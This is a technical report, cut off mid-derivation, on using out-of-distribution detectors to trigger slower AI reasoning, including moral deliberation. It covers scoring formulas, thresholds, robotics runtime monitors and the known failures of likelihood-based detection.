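# Statistical novelty and moral novelty: out-of-distribution detection as a trigger for AI deliberation

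## Why an unusual input might call for slower reasoning

Out-of-distribution detection is a branch of machine learning that aims to recognise inputs unlike the data a system learned from. Examples of such inputs are a spam filter's first message in a new alphabet and a flooded aisle in front of a warehouse robot. Engineers use detectors to make a system abstain, ask a person or gather more information. A detector can also trigger slower reasoning. The system answers most requests with a quick learned response, but works step by step through any request the detector marks as unusual before acting on it.

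This proposal is difficult to apply to moral decisions because a strangely worded request can raise no moral question, while an ordinary one can put someone in danger or raise a question with no agreed answer. The rest of this report is about how far statistical novelty can stand in for moral novelty.

### Two processes and a trigger

The distinction between fast and slow reasoning comes from dual-process theories in psychology, which Daniel Kahneman made popular in *Thinking, Fast and Slow*. These theories divide thought into a fast, intuitive kind and a slow, deliberate kind. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026), a guide to AI models for quick decisions, puts fast thought at milliseconds and slow thought at seconds to minutes. It also describes an objection from Keren and Schul that these features don't always occur together in experiments, so a process can be fast yet deliberate,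 or slow yet automatic. An engineer can use the distinction without settling this dispute. Here the fast process is a quick learned response, and the slow process is step-by-step deliberation that takes more computation and can replace or correct that response.

Slow reasoning takes more time, which is the reason to keep a fast method as well. *Thinking Fast and Slow in Human and Machine Intelligence* describes SOFAI, an architecture that combines fast solvers, which rely on past experience, with slow solvers, which reason. In one test, a simulated agent had to find an unknown goal on a grid and was penalized for moves that broke hidden constraints. Over 500 routes on each of ten grids, the fast solver alone took an average of 26 units of time per route and incurred penalties of 622. The slow solver alone reduced the penalties to 208 but took 236 units. The combination took 100 units and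 incurred penalties of 156, though results varied a great deal between routes.

The trigger is the rule that decides, in each case, whether to call the slow process. Existing systems use different triggers. In SOFAI, a separate component checks the fast solver's confidence and track record, and may then weigh the expected gain from slow reasoning against the resources it would use. *When to Think Deeply* (2026) describes a gate that suppresses the fast answer when slow reasoning seems likely to help enough. With Anthropic's *adaptive thinking*, the language model determines whether to think, and how much, from the complexity of each request. OpenAI has tried a trigger based on topics. Willison (2025) quotes Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, on a test in which conversations about sensitive and emotional topics may switch to a reasoning model, or to a version of GPT-5 meant for such conversations.

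A trigger can miss a case that needed slow reasoning or raise a false alarm on one that didn't. These errors are rarely equally harmful, so a rather poor signal may still be useful. *Toward Artificial Metacognition* (Shakarian, 2026), a survey of AI systems that monitor their own work, describes a system that turns text into equations. Fewer than half of its error alarms were correct (a precision of 0.488), yet the system as a whole reached an accuracy of 0.877. The survey treats such signals as low-compute cues for more compute-intensive processing, and it includes out-of-distribution detectors among them.

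Delay matters more when the situation keeps changing during deliberation. Bailo (2026), in *System Switch*, had a fast model play the video game Doom with a slower reasoner on call. The game kept running while the reasoner worked, so twelve seconds of thought took twelve seconds of play. On stored questions, with no time pressure, accuracy was 13 percentage points higher when the reasoner took the fast model's least confident decisions than when it took the same share at random (8 points when the answer options were shuffled). Bailo had used separate games to choose the fast model and the share of decisions to hand over. In live play, no version reached the exit. One of Bailo's signals is called "novelty", but it fires when the player has reached no new part of the map for fifteen seconds. It therefore detects a lack of progress, which can occur in an entirely familiar corridor.

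### The appeal of unusualness

A learned response generalises from examples, so it is best supported where there were many of them. *Reasoning in machine vision by learning fast and slow thinking* (2025) describes human thought in similar terms, saying that people decide quickly by drawing on prior experience and reason slowly in unfamiliar situations. The psychologist Joshua Greene has defended a moral version of this idea. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) treats it as inevitable that robots in real settings will meet situations outside their training distribution, where their behaviour becomes unreliable and hard to predict.

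How much unfamiliar data reduces a classifier's accuracy depends on how the data differ, however. *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them* (2021) reports that a classifier trained to tell favourable from unfavourable film reviews scored 93.8% on reviews from its own collection and 94.4% on Yelp reviews of businesses. Another classifier, which judged whether one sentence follows from another, fell from 90.1% to 67.5% on sentence pairs from a different collection. Distance from past data is therefore a reason to doubt a quick answer, though the doubt is sometimes unnecessary.

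Designers also don't need to list dangers in advance to use this cue. *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models* (Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues, 2024) considers a delivery drone whose landing zone is covered in burning debris. The flight software can still land there, and its ordinary checks may all pass. Designers could add a check for obstructed landing zones, but other unforeseen hazards would remain. The drone therefore compares its present observation with a store of earlier, uneventful ones, and calls a language model to reason about the scene if it finds nothing similar, so nobody has to anticipate burning debris. OpenAI's topic rule lacks this advantage because somebody must first decide which topics count as sensitive.

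*Real-Time Out-of-Distribution Failure Prevention via Multi-Modal Reasoning* (2025), from the same robotics group, extends the idea by having the reasoning stage also work out the safe alternative, instead of relying on fallbacks that engineers wrote in advance. Both papers allow that an unusual input may be harmless. In Sinha and colleagues' system, the slow stage also identifies harmless anomalies so that the drone can carry on.

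### What counts as unusual

An example will make the remaining terms easier to follow. Suppose a home-care agency sends carers to people's homes to help them wash, cook them a meal or give them medicines. An AI assistant books, moves and cancels these visits in response to messages from clients, relatives and other organisations.

The reference data are the past inputs with which the system compares a new one, such as every message the agency received over the last three years. An in-distribution input, such as "Could Tuesday's visit be an hour later?", comes from the same distribution as those data, meaning the same overall pattern of what arrives and how often. An out-of-distribution (OOD) input, such as a message asking a carer to witness a will, comes from a different distribution. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021), a survey of the field, adds that "distribution" has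 to be defined for each application. For example, the request about the will may be new to the calendar assistant but routine for a solicitor's office.

An input can differ from the reference data through a semantic shift or a background shift. A semantic shift is a change in the content that matters for the task. *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them* gives the example of a flight-booking system that receives a request for meal vouchers. A background shift is a change of style, genre or topic that doesn't change the right answer. When a system moves from film reviews to book reviews, it sees "book" instead of "movie", but "beautifully" still signals praise. Image researchers use the term covariate shift for changes such as unfamiliar lighting on a familiar object.

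*COOkeD* (2025), a paper on image classifiers, uses the two kinds of shift to separate near-OOD from far-OOD inputs. Near-OOD inputs differ from the reference data only in content, which makes them harder to detect. An example would be the request about the will, written in the usual two polite lines. Far-OOD inputs also differ strongly in manner, as would a lift engineer's fault log in German, sent to the assistant by mistake.

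Researchers disagree on whether a detector should flag inputs that differ only in manner. *COOkeD* counts such inputs as in-distribution because a good classifier should handle them. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* notes that some other work tries to detect them because they often lower accuracy. This report uses the wider definition, under which either kind of shift can make an input out-of-distribution.

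### Scores, thresholds and error rates

A novelty detector scores how unusual each input is. Many detectors for text begin with an embedding, a list of numbers that a neural network computes from the text so that messages with similar meanings, such as "Cancel Tuesday" and "No visit on Tuesday, please", get similar lists. The detector flags any input that scores above a threshold, which the agency might set so that only one in twenty of its past messages would have been flagged.

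Researchers often evaluate these detectors by AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that the detector scores a random target case above a random ordinary case. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. If the assistant's detector has an AUROC of 0.9 for messages in verse, a random verse message will score higher than a random ordinary one nine times out of ten.

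An AUROC measures how well a score separates two particular groups, and it can change sharply when the groups change. Bailo used it to measure how well a fast model's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones. One small model reached 0.89 across all situations in the game, but only 0.52, about chance, among situations of the same kind. Its confidence was high for fights and doors, which it handled well, and low for exits, which it handled badly, but within each kind its confidence did not help identify its mistakes. A detector with a high AUROC for detecting messages in verse may likewise be unable to detect messages that need moral thought.

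*OpenOOD v1.5* (2023), a benchmark for image detectors, notes that AUROC needs no threshold, whereas FPR@95 measures performance at a single threshold. FPR@95 is the error rate on one group of inputs when the detector classifies 95% of the other group correctly, and papers differ on which group is which. *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them* sets the threshold so that the detector catches 95% of OOD inputs, then measures the share of ordinary inputs it wrongly flags. By this convention, if the agency's detector catches 95 of 100 OOD messages and flags 200 of 1,000 ordinary ones, its FPR@95 is 20%. Under the opposite convention, the detector accepts 95% of ordinary inputs, and FPR@95 is the share of OOD inputs it misses.

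An error rate of 20% can produce many false alarms when odd messages are rare. If one message in a thousand is odd, the agency would get roughly 210 false alarms for each odd message its detector caught.

### Three requests to the scheduling assistant

A client writes: "Prithee let Thursday's nurse on Friday knock, / For Thursday calls me forth at nine o'clock." Nothing in three years of messages resembles this Elizabethan couplet, so a detector that responds to style will probably flag it. The client wants to move a visit from Thursday to Friday. The request is rare, but little is at stake and the agency's usual practice settles it.

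(b) "Please cancel tomorrow's visit for Mrs K." Thousands of past messages look like this one, but tomorrow's visit brings Mrs K. her insulin, and nobody else will come. Her health depends on what the assistant does, so the stakes are higher than in an ordinary cancellation. The case is still not morally new, because accepted guidance covers it. An agency does not leave a client without essential medicine because of a one-line message. It finds out who sent the message and arranges cover.

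Developers also have reason to limit thinking on messages like (b). Anthropic's documentation suggests that a developer may add an instruction to answer "routine confirmations" without deliberation, but warns that less thinking may reduce quality on tasks that benefit from it. A developer could easily treat one-line cancellations as routine confirmations too.

(c) "Mrs K. consents to the cancellation of Thursday's visit." The wording is again routine, but the sender is a software agent that manages Mrs K.'s correspondence and claims to consent on her behalf. Suppose the agency's rules cover consent from the client and from a relative with legal authority, and no law, policy or settled custom establishes whether a program may give it. Suppose also that Thursday's carer comes only to do the ironing. Little is then at stake, but the case is still morally novel because it has a morally relevant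 feature, consent by a machine on a person's behalf, that accepted rules and past cases do not resolve. For the assistant's own task, however, (c) is a familiar kind of message, a cancellation.

Slower reasoning about an unusual input is worthwhile only if it can change what the system does. *Principled Under Pressure* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) offers some evidence that it can. Two open language models under pressure to break a rule were less likely to choose the rule-breaking option when they first reasoned about the stakes than when they first restated the situation within the same length limit. Both models were small, at seven and eight billion parameters, and chose from fixed menus. The paper also cites a contrary result from Rakshit and colleagues (2026), who found that reasoning before acting did not by itself bring a model's actions into line with its stated values.

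Reasoning increased compliance with the written rule even where compliance did harm. In a further set of scenarios, following an approval procedure let a loss fall on an absent third party. A larger model, GPT-OSS-20B, chose to depart from the procedure and prevent the loss in 140 of 258 scenarios without reasoning, but in only 65 with it. This gives some hope for (b), where the accepted rule protects Mrs K. In (c) there is no accepted rule, and the experiment did not test any case like that.

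## How a novelty detector scores an input and calls the slow process

To build a novelty detector, a designer chooses which past inputs count as ordinary, how to represent an input, how to score its distance from the ordinary ones, and what threshold score triggers the slow process. The designer also has to decide what the system does while the slow process runs, which is difficult if the system is a drone in flight.

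### Reference data and representation

The reference data should come from conditions the system handles well. Sinha and colleagues, who built the delivery drone's detector, store only observations from when the robot was safe and reliable. If the home-care agency instead stored every message from the last three years, including a type of request its assistant regularly mishandled, new requests of that type would look ordinary and raise no alarm.

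The variety of the stored observations matters more than their number. Sinha and colleagues tested their detector on text descriptions of what a warehouse robot, a self-driving taxi and an air taxi might encounter. Accuracy rose more and more slowly as they added randomly chosen observations to the store, but it rose steadily with the share of ordinary concepts the store covered. Another thousand requests to move a visit would probably do little to improve the agency's detector, but a few hospital discharge notices might stop it from flagging every such notice.

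The reference data are separate from the much larger collection that trained the embedding model. In *Is Fine-tuning Needed?*, Uppaal, Hu and Li (2023) define "in-distribution" by the task's data. A couplet is therefore out-of-distribution for an agency whose clients never write in verse, even if the model trained on thousands of sonnets.

How an input is represented determines which differences the novelty detector can register. In Sinha and colleagues' system, an object detector lists what is visible and where, such as an object "on the red box" or "on the ground", and a language model computes an embedding of this list. The system compares these embeddings rather than the camera images themselves. Of the nine language models they tried, larger ones were not reliably more accurate. MPNet, a model with 110 million parameters trained to produce embeddings, often did better than one three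 times as large. Choosing among several score formulas made no significant difference.

### Four ways to score an input

In the formulas below, a higher score means a more unusual input, and $x$ is the list of numbers that represents the input.

The most direct score is likelihood. The designer fits a probability distribution to the reference data and computes

$$s(x) = -\log p(x),$$

where $p(x)$ is the probability density at $x$. Inputs in crowded regions get low scores and inputs in nearly empty regions get high ones. The designer must assume something about the shape of the distribution, however. A common choice is a Gaussian mixture, which treats the data as several overlapping bell-shaped clouds.

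For a single cloud, the Mahalanobis distance gives the same ranking as likelihood and is easier to interpret. It measures how far an input lies from the centre, relative to how widely the data spread in that direction. Its square is

$$D^2(x) = (x-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (x-\mu),$$

where $\mu$ is the mean of the reference data and $\Sigma$ is their covariance matrix, which records how much each dimension varies and how the dimensions vary together.

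Suppose an embedding had only two dimensions, uncorrelated, with means of 0 and variances of 4 and 1. The squared Mahalanobis distance would then be $x_1^2/4 + x_2^2/1$. The points (3, 0) and (0, 3) are both three units from the centre, but their squared Mahalanobis distances are 2.25 and 9. In two dimensions, the chance that an ordinary Gaussian point has a squared distance above $t$ is $e^{-t/2}$, so 95% of ordinary points fall below $-2\ln 0.05$, or about 5.99. Only (0, 3) exceeds this threshold and raises an alarm. About a third of ordinary points are at least as far out as (3, 0) by this measure, compared with about one in ninety for (0, 3).

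Reference data often fall into known classes, such as bookings, changes and cancellations. The detector can then compute a mean for each class and score an input by its distance to the closest mean, so that a typical cancellation does not get a high novelty score just because most messages are bookings. Uppaal and colleagues use this version.

Nearest-neighbour distance requires no assumption about shape. Uppaal and colleagues scale every embedding to length 1 and compute

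$$s(x) = \lVert z - z_k \rVert_2,$$

where $z$ is the new input's scaled embedding and $z_k$ is that of its $k$-th closest neighbour in the reference data. If the agency's past messages formed a ring with an empty middle, a message at the exact centre would have a Mahalanobis distance of zero, although it resembled no past message at all. Its nearest-neighbour distance would be large.

The simplest score in Sinha and colleagues' system is closely related. It is based on the past observation whose embedding points in the direction most similar to the present one's, as measured by cosine similarity. For embeddings of length 1, the squared distance equals two minus twice the cosine similarity, so both methods pick the same nearest neighbour. A similarity of 0.95 corresponds to a distance of 0.32, and a similarity of 0.6 to a distance of 0.89.

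The maximum softmax probability comes from the fast process itself. A classifier computes a raw value $f_c$ for each possible answer $c$ and converts these values into probabilities that add up to 1. The score is one minus the largest of them:

$$s(x) = 1 - \max_c \frac{e^{f_c}}{\sum_j e^{f_j}}.$$

If the assistant's raw values for "cancel", "move" and "book" are 4, 1 and 0, "cancel" gets a probability of 94% and the message scores 0.06. With values of 1.2, 1.0 and 0.8, the leading answer gets only 40% and the message scores 0.60. This score needs no stored messages, but it measures uncertainty among the known answers rather than distance from past inputs. A classifier can assign a very high probability to one answer even when the input is unlike anything in its training data. In Uppaal and colleagues' experiments with fine-tuned models, the distance scores consistently did better.

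### Setting the threshold

The value of 5.99 is correct only for Gaussian data in two dimensions. Real embeddings have hundreds of dimensions and need not be Gaussian, so designers usually take the threshold from the data. They score a set of ordinary inputs that they did not use to fit the detector, and choose a value that 95% of those scores do not exceed. If $s_1, \dots, s_N$ are the scores, the threshold is

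$$\tau = \inf\left\{ q : \frac{1}{N}\,\bigl|\{ i : s_i \le q \}\bigr| \ge 0.95 \right\}.$$

With 1,000 held-out messages, the 95th percentile is the 950th-lowest score. Sinha and colleagues use their stored observations instead of held-out ones, but they remove each observation from the store while scoring it, because it would otherwise match itself perfectly.

This procedure needs no examples of unusual inputs, which are hard to collect in advance. For the same reason, it controls only the rate of false alarms. Choosing 95% means about 5% of ordinary inputs will raise an alarm, as long as future ordinary inputs resemble those held out. The procedure does not measure how many unusual inputs the detector will miss.

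A false-alarm rate of 5% per input can become much higher per task. A monitor that checks a car's surroundings twice a second makes 7,200 checks an hour, which would produce 360 false alarms at that rate. *Progress Probes $P^2$* (2026), a paper on monitors for robots, therefore counts a false positive whenever the monitor fires at any point in a successful run. If checks were independent, a run of 60 checks with a 5% rate would have a 95% chance of at least one false alarm. The actual chance would be lower because successive camera images resemble each other, but a designer may still need a much stricter threshold. A stricter threshold tends to delay the alarm in runs that do fail, so the paper also judges monitors by their detection time.

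### Separating one domain of text from another

Detectors are very good at recognising text from an entirely different source. Uppaal and colleagues tested this with RoBERTa, a language model from 2019. Their main reference data were posts from 20 Newsgroups, a collection of online discussions sorted by topic. The out-of-distribution texts came from seven other collections, including film reviews, image captions, news headlines and requests to a digital assistant.

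When RoBERTa was not fine-tuned (trained further) on the newsgroup posts, the Mahalanobis and nearest-neighbour scores each had an AUROC of 1.000 on six of the seven collections. At a threshold that accepted 95% of newsgroup posts, neither score missed any foreign texts in those six. The exception was a collection of long film reviews, where the Mahalanobis score had an AUROC of 0.990 and missed 1.2%. Fine-tuning made detection worse. On one collection of sentence pairs, the best fine-tuned model missed 24.8% of the foreign texts, whereas the original model missed none.

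The original RoBERTa gives all texts from one source similar embeddings, so texts from a different source form a separate cluster. Fine-tuning splits the newsgroup posts into a cluster for each topic, and foreign texts then fall into the gaps between clusters. But the original model cannot sort posts by topic. Training only a final layer on top of it gave 61% accuracy, compared with 86% for full fine-tuning. An agency that wanted to detect foreign texts and classify posts well might therefore run two models.

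Unusual content from the same source is much harder to detect. Uppaal and colleagues split one collection of news headlines by category, using some categories as reference data and the rest as out-of-distribution texts. With the original model, the Mahalanobis score had an AUROC of only 0.550 and missed 94% of headlines from the unfamiliar categories. The nearest-neighbour score had an AUROC of 0.816 and missed 85%. Fine-tuning helped in this case, but the best models still missed almost half. This suggests that the agency's detector would easily flag a German fault log from a lift engineer, but could well miss a polite two-line request to witness a will.

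### Familiar objects in misleading combinations

Robots have a similar problem. *Semantic Anomaly Detection with Large Language Models* (Elhafsi, Sinha and colleagues, 2023) describes Tesla cars whose automatic driving switched off because a truck ahead was carrying unlit traffic lights, and others that braked for a picture of a stop sign on a billboard. The cars had correctly recognised the objects, which were all familiar, but were misled by how they were combined. The researchers call such cases semantic anomalies.

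Their monitor had a language model reason about every observation it sampled. In a driving simulator, an object detector turned the camera image into a list of objects twice a second, with some context such as "near the road". The language model, text-davinci-003, then reasoned step by step about whether anything listed could cause unsafe or unexpected behaviour.

The monitor caught 92% of 50 semantic anomalies and raised false alarms on 22% of 1,585 ordinary observations. An anomaly counted as caught if the monitor raised even one alarm while the anomaly was in view, which favours the monitor. Most of its mistakes came from the object detector, which sometimes reported real stop signs as pictures on billboards. When given correct lists of objects, the monitor caught every anomaly, and its false alarm rate fell to 8%.

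Two conventional detectors, with thresholds set for 5% false alarms on ordinary drives, did much worse on the same scenes. One fitted a Gaussian mixture to image features and flagged images with low likelihood, which caught 48% of the anomalies. The other, SCOD, estimates how uncertain an object detector is about its output, and caught 30%. However, when the task was to find the object detector's mistakes, SCOD found 80% and the language model found 9%. SCOD's threshold in this test allowed false alarms on almost half of the correct detections. A system may therefore need both types of monitor.

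Another test used a robot arm that had to put coloured blocks into bowls. The researchers added an object that resembled a block or a bowl, such as a spatula with a square purple head. The language model flagged 86% of these scenes, while an autoencoder flagged 51%. An autoencoder is a network that learns to compress and rebuild ordinary images and rebuilds unfamiliar ones badly. Predicting whether the arm would fail was harder, because the arm failed about 30% of the time even without an added object.

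### A fast alarm followed by a slow judgement

Other systems reason only after an alarm. *Runtime Monitoring of Deep Neural Networks Using Top-Down Context Models* (Roy, Cobb and colleagues, 2022) proposed a monitor with two layers. The fast layer estimates how likely a combination of input, output and explanation is, where the explanation records which parts of the input influenced the network's answer. The deliberative layer uses a graph of the objects in a scene to find those that are out of place. In the paper's dual-process account, the deliberative layer becomes active when the fast layer finds a large discrepancy. The monitor can therefore miss a scene where familiar objects are out of place, because the fast layer may not find a large discrepancy.

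Sinha and colleagues reduce this problem by applying the fast score to a written description of the scene. The phrase "a traffic light on a truck" is unusual in a store of ordinary driving scenes, even though its parts are common. They tested several monitors on the simulated driving scenes that Elhafsi and colleagues had created:

| Monitor | Input | Anomalies caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
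| Similarity to past scenes, Mistral embeddings | List of objects | 95% | 5% |
| Similarity to past scenes, MPNet embeddings | List of objects | 69% | 5% |
| GPT-4, answering directly | List of objects | 74% | 19% |
| Similarity to past scenes, CLIP embeddings | Image | 86% | 5% |
| GPT-4V, reasoning first | Image | 89% | 10% |
| Mahalanobis distance | Image | 40% | 13% |
| SCOD | Image | 40% | 6% |

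The Mistral and MPNet results assume that the list of objects is correct, which a real camera system could not guarantee. The CLIP result depended on the reference data, and false alarms rose to 57% when that data left out the routes where the anomalies appeared. Even so, the best fast score matched or exceeded the slower models at detecting anomalies. Its advantage is that it compares the scene with the robot's own experience, which would not fit into a prompt.

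The fast score also takes much less time than step-by-step reasoning. On a small computer suitable for a drone, listing the objects and computing an MPNet embedding took about 0.05 seconds. Step-by-step reasoning, with the models queried over the internet, took an average of 3.1 seconds with GPT-3.5 and 18.9 seconds with GPT-4. A drone flying at 2.5 metres per second covers 13 centimetres while the fast score is computed, 8 metres while GPT-3.5 reasons and 47 metres while GPT-4 does.

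The drone has to remain safe over that distance. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026), a survey, warns that the delay while a monitor diagnoses a problem may cause the collision the monitor was meant to prevent. Sinha and colleagues use the flight planner to handle this delay. During normal flight, the planner keeps at least one way to abort available, such as landing in a field or a car park. After an alarm, it keeps the drone on a path from which every abort option available at that moment stays within reach for as long as the slow process might take. This usually makes the drone slow down. When the answer arrives, the drone either carries on or takes the abort option the language model chose.

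The researchers prove that the drone will reach the chosen landing area within a fixed number of steps. The proof assumes that the planner starts with a feasible option, that its model of the drone's motion is correct and that the language model answers before a set deadline. In 500 simulated flights, the drone always reached the area that the language model chose. A planner that ignored the delay succeeded in 23% of flights, and one that looked for an escape only after detecting danger succeeded in 15%. The main simulation allowed 1.5 seconds for an answer, less than half the average time GPT-3.5 later took in the hardware tests. The researchers used separate measurements of the delay to set the deadline for the real drone.

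Being able to land safely is of little use if the slow process makes the wrong choice. In the air-taxi scenarios, GPT-4 with step-by-step reasoning called for a safety measure in 89% of dangerous anomalies and 10% of harmless ones. Without the reasoning, these figures were 65% and 6%. Llama 2, a much smaller model, did barely better than chance. On the real drone, an unfamiliar keyboard on the ground set off the alarm, and the language model correctly let the drone land. Sinha and colleagues suggest that the detector could learn from such decisions, so that another keyboard would not set off the alarm.

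Errors in the two stages compound. If a detector caught 95% of dangerous anomalies and the slow process handled 89% of those correctly, the whole system would handle about 85% correctly. Shakarian cites a similar theoretical result, that a cue can identify errors very accurately without improving a classifier's overall accuracy, because the system still has to find the right correction.

### Reasoning in advance, or all the time

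*Real-Time Out-of-Distribution Failure Prevention via Multi-Modal Reasoning* presents FORTRESS, a later system that does most of its slow reasoning before anything goes wrong. During normal operation, a model that handles images and text looks for places where the robot could retreat, such as empty flat roofs, and the system stores their coordinates. A reasoning model also lists general types of danger, such as "near human" or "high temperature". FORTRESS relies on an existing monitor to raise an alarm, and then quickly plans a route to one of the stored places.

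On the way, the robot has to avoid dangers it has never encountered. FORTRESS compares embeddings of the surroundings at each point on the route with embeddings of each type of danger. It treats a point as unsafe if the similarity is unusually high compared with past safe observations. A ladder alone may be acceptable, but a person on a ladder is close to the danger type "worker injury". The score therefore measures closeness to an expected type of danger, whereas an ordinary novelty score measures only distance from past observations.

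With ten types of danger and the best of three embedding models for each dataset, this method reached a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on safe and unsafe descriptions) of 0.97 for a simulated boat, 0.90 for a simulated vehicle and 0.90 for a real four-legged robot. The best reasoning model that had to answer immediately reached 0.83, 0.86 and 0.87. The method's accuracy depended heavily on the embedding model, and the weakest of the three reached only 0.66 on the real robot.

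Another approach is to make the slow process fast enough to run continuously. In *A Semantic Observer Layer for Autonomous Vehicles*, Runwal, Gajare and colleagues (2026) cut the response time of a seven-billion-parameter model from about 25 seconds to about half a second, mainly by storing its parameters at lower precision and speeding up part of its computation. The model runs once or twice a second alongside the car's normal controls and hands over to a fail-safe system if it finds an anomaly. It looks for violations of expectations set out in a prompt, such as an object where cars should drive, and does not compare inputs with past data.

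On images of damaged and undamaged roads, 83% of the model's alarms were correct, but it found only 47% of the damage. One method of compressing the model reduced the share of video anomalies it found to 10.6%. The model answers only "normal" or "anomaly", so engineers have no threshold to adjust. *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Anomaly Detection in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) had several language models add a confidence score to the same two labels, which would let engineers set a threshold.

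### Triggers that do not measure novelty

Other recent driving systems call the slow process for different reasons. *Cognitive Dual-Process Planning for Autonomous Driving with Structured Scene Knowledge* (2026) describes a planner that reasons step by step only about scenes that seem complex. It achieved 80.1% planning accuracy and responded in 430 milliseconds on average, compared with 73.9% and 402 milliseconds without reasoning, and 77.9% and 520 milliseconds when it reasoned about every scene. False alarms can therefore lower accuracy as well as waste time; in one example, full reasoning led the planner to identify a risk that did not exist and make an unnecessarily cautious manoeuvre.

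Uncertainty is another common trigger. Ang et al. (2026), in *ASSCG*, mention a planner that calls its slow module when its uncertainty about where the car should go next is high, but caution that such uncertainty estimates can be unreliable in rare situations with other road users. A trigger matters most in those situations. Systems that look for known difficult cases often need examples that people have selected or labelled. *DRIFT* (2026) lets engineers choose how often the language model reasons, or bypass it altogether without a drop in driving performance. *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026), a survey of reasoning in self-driving cars, recommends testing the reliability of the trigger as well as the accuracy of the reasoning.

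Bailo's Doom player, from October 2026, calls its reasoner in response to low confidence or a lack of progress. The confidence signal fires when the fast model's leading answer stays below a set probability for three decisions in a row. The other four signals fire when:

- the player has hardly moved for five seconds and no enemy is in sight
- the game could not carry out three of the last six commands
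- at least 80% of the commands in the last fifteen seconds were the same
- the player has reached no new place for fifteen seconds (the "novelty" signal).

None of these signals, including "novelty", compares the present scene with reference data, so none is out-of-distribution detection. A strange room would not open the gate as long as the fast model was confident and the player kept moving. Similarly, if the agency's assistant used Bailo's signals, it could move the visit in the Elizabethan couplet without deliberating.

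Bailo also tested whether the reasoning or just the interruption was useful. In some games, the same gate triggered a fixed command to explore instead of a call to the reasoner. Committing to either the reasoner's plan or the fixed command made the player cover more of the map and open more doors, though it died more often with the fixed command. When told that some doors need keys, the reasoner mistook ordinary doors for locked ones because the text it received did not distinguish them.

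Signals based on lack of progress also fire only after several seconds of unsuccessful play. A game allows this delay because the player can usually try something else. But the agency's assistant may act on a message only once, and a cancelled insulin visit would look like a completed task.

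## How novelty detectors fail at their own task

All four scores assume that unfamiliar inputs will score differently from ordinary ones. Experiments on images in 2018 showed that likelihood can rank two collections almost exactly backwards, rating the unfamiliar images as more likely than the ordinary ones. This can happen even though likelihood looks like the most principled of the four scores, because it comes from an explicit model of the ordinary data, and a better model ought to make a better detector.

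### House numbers that looked like ordinary photographs

*Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2018) tested deep generative models, neural networks that learn a probability distribution over whole images and can then compute the likelihood of a new one. Some of the models were trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs of familiar things such as frogs, ships and trucks. These models assigned higher likelihoods to SVHN, a collection of house numbers photographed from the street, than to CIFAR-10 itself. They seemed to have captured low-level statistics of the images instead of what the images showed.

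*Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Ren, Liu and colleagues, 2019) repeated the comparison with a model called PixelCNN++ and found that likelihood had an AUROC of 0.095 for detecting house numbers. This means the model assigned a higher likelihood to a random house number than to a random photograph about nine times out of ten.

Inverting the score would not solve the problem. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem (2021) point out in *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection* that the reversal happens only when the unfamiliar images are simpler than the familiar ones. Models trained on house numbers correctly give photographs a lower likelihood. An inverted score would catch the house numbers but miss random noise, which the original score detects perfectly.

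### Simple images and common backgrounds

Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues (2019), in *Input Complexity and Out-of-Distribution Detection with Likelihood-Based Generative Models*, traced the reversal to the complexity of the images. They took a model trained on CIFAR-10 and tested it on images from eleven other collections. The model assigned the highest likelihoods to images of a single flat colour, followed by handwritten characters on black backgrounds, and the lowest to random noise. The researchers then averaged the noise images over larger and larger blocks until each was one flat colour. Likelihood rose as the images became simpler, although none ever looked like a photograph.

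A compressed file gives a rough measure of complexity, since a simple image takes fewer bits to store. Across all the collections, compressed size and likelihood had a correlation stronger than −0.9. Serrà and colleagues therefore subtracted one from the other:

$$S(x) = -\log_2 p(x) - L(x),$$

where $p(x)$ is the model's likelihood and $L(x)$ is the compressed size, both measured in bits per number in the image. Suppose the model needs 2.4 bits for a house number and 3.4 for a photograph, so that the house number looks more ordinary. If a general-purpose compressor needs 2.0 and 4.0 bits, the scores are 0.4 and −0.6, and the house number now looks more unusual. The model has learned how to describe photographs better than the compressor can, but it has no such advantage with house numbers.

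With Glow, another generative model, this correction raised the AUROC for house numbers from 0.083 to 0.950. It helped much less with CIFAR-100, a collection of photographs of other subjects, where the AUROC rose from 0.582 to 0.736 with Glow and only from 0.526 to 0.535 with PixelCNN++. Correcting for complexity helps most when the foreign images are much simpler than the familiar ones, so the harder problem of detecting new content in a familiar form remains.

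Ren and colleagues proposed a similar correction for a different reason. They divided an input into a background, which many kinds of input share, and a semantic part that is characteristic of the ordinary data. In text, the background might be common words such as "the" and "of". Background can dominate likelihood simply because there is so much of it. To remove its influence, they trained a second model on randomly altered copies of the ordinary data. The alterations destroy characteristic patterns but leave the overall statistics much as they were. The new score is the log of a likelihood ratio,

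$$\mathrm{LLR}(x) = \log \frac{p_\theta(x)}{p_{\theta_0}(x)},$$

where $p_\theta$ is the original model and $p_{\theta_0}$ is the background model. A low value suggests an OOD input, because the original model explains it little better than the background model does.

The main test used DNA fragments, each 250 letters long. Laboratories that identify bacteria from such fragments often encounter species that nobody has catalogued. Ren and colleagues treated ten bacterial classes known by 2011 as ordinary, and 60 classes discovered after 2016 as OOD. Raw likelihood had an AUROC of 0.626, partly because it depended heavily on the share of the letters G and C in a fragment, which varies between bacteria for reasons unrelated to novelty. The likelihood ratio raised the AUROC to 0.755, but still ranked about one pair in four wrongly. No other method they tried did better, and Mahalanobis distance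 reached only 0.525. The researchers also used 60 further classes, discovered between 2011 and 2016, to choose the background model's settings. Designers often have no such examples of unusual inputs, although the paper also describes tuning on simulated ones.

On house numbers the ratio did far better, with an AUROC of about 0.93.

### High density without high probability

Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem show why a reversal can occur even if the model is perfect. When inputs from a distribution $Q$ reach a model $P$, their average log-likelihood is

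$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim Q}[\log p(x)] = -D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q\,\|\,P) - H(Q).$$

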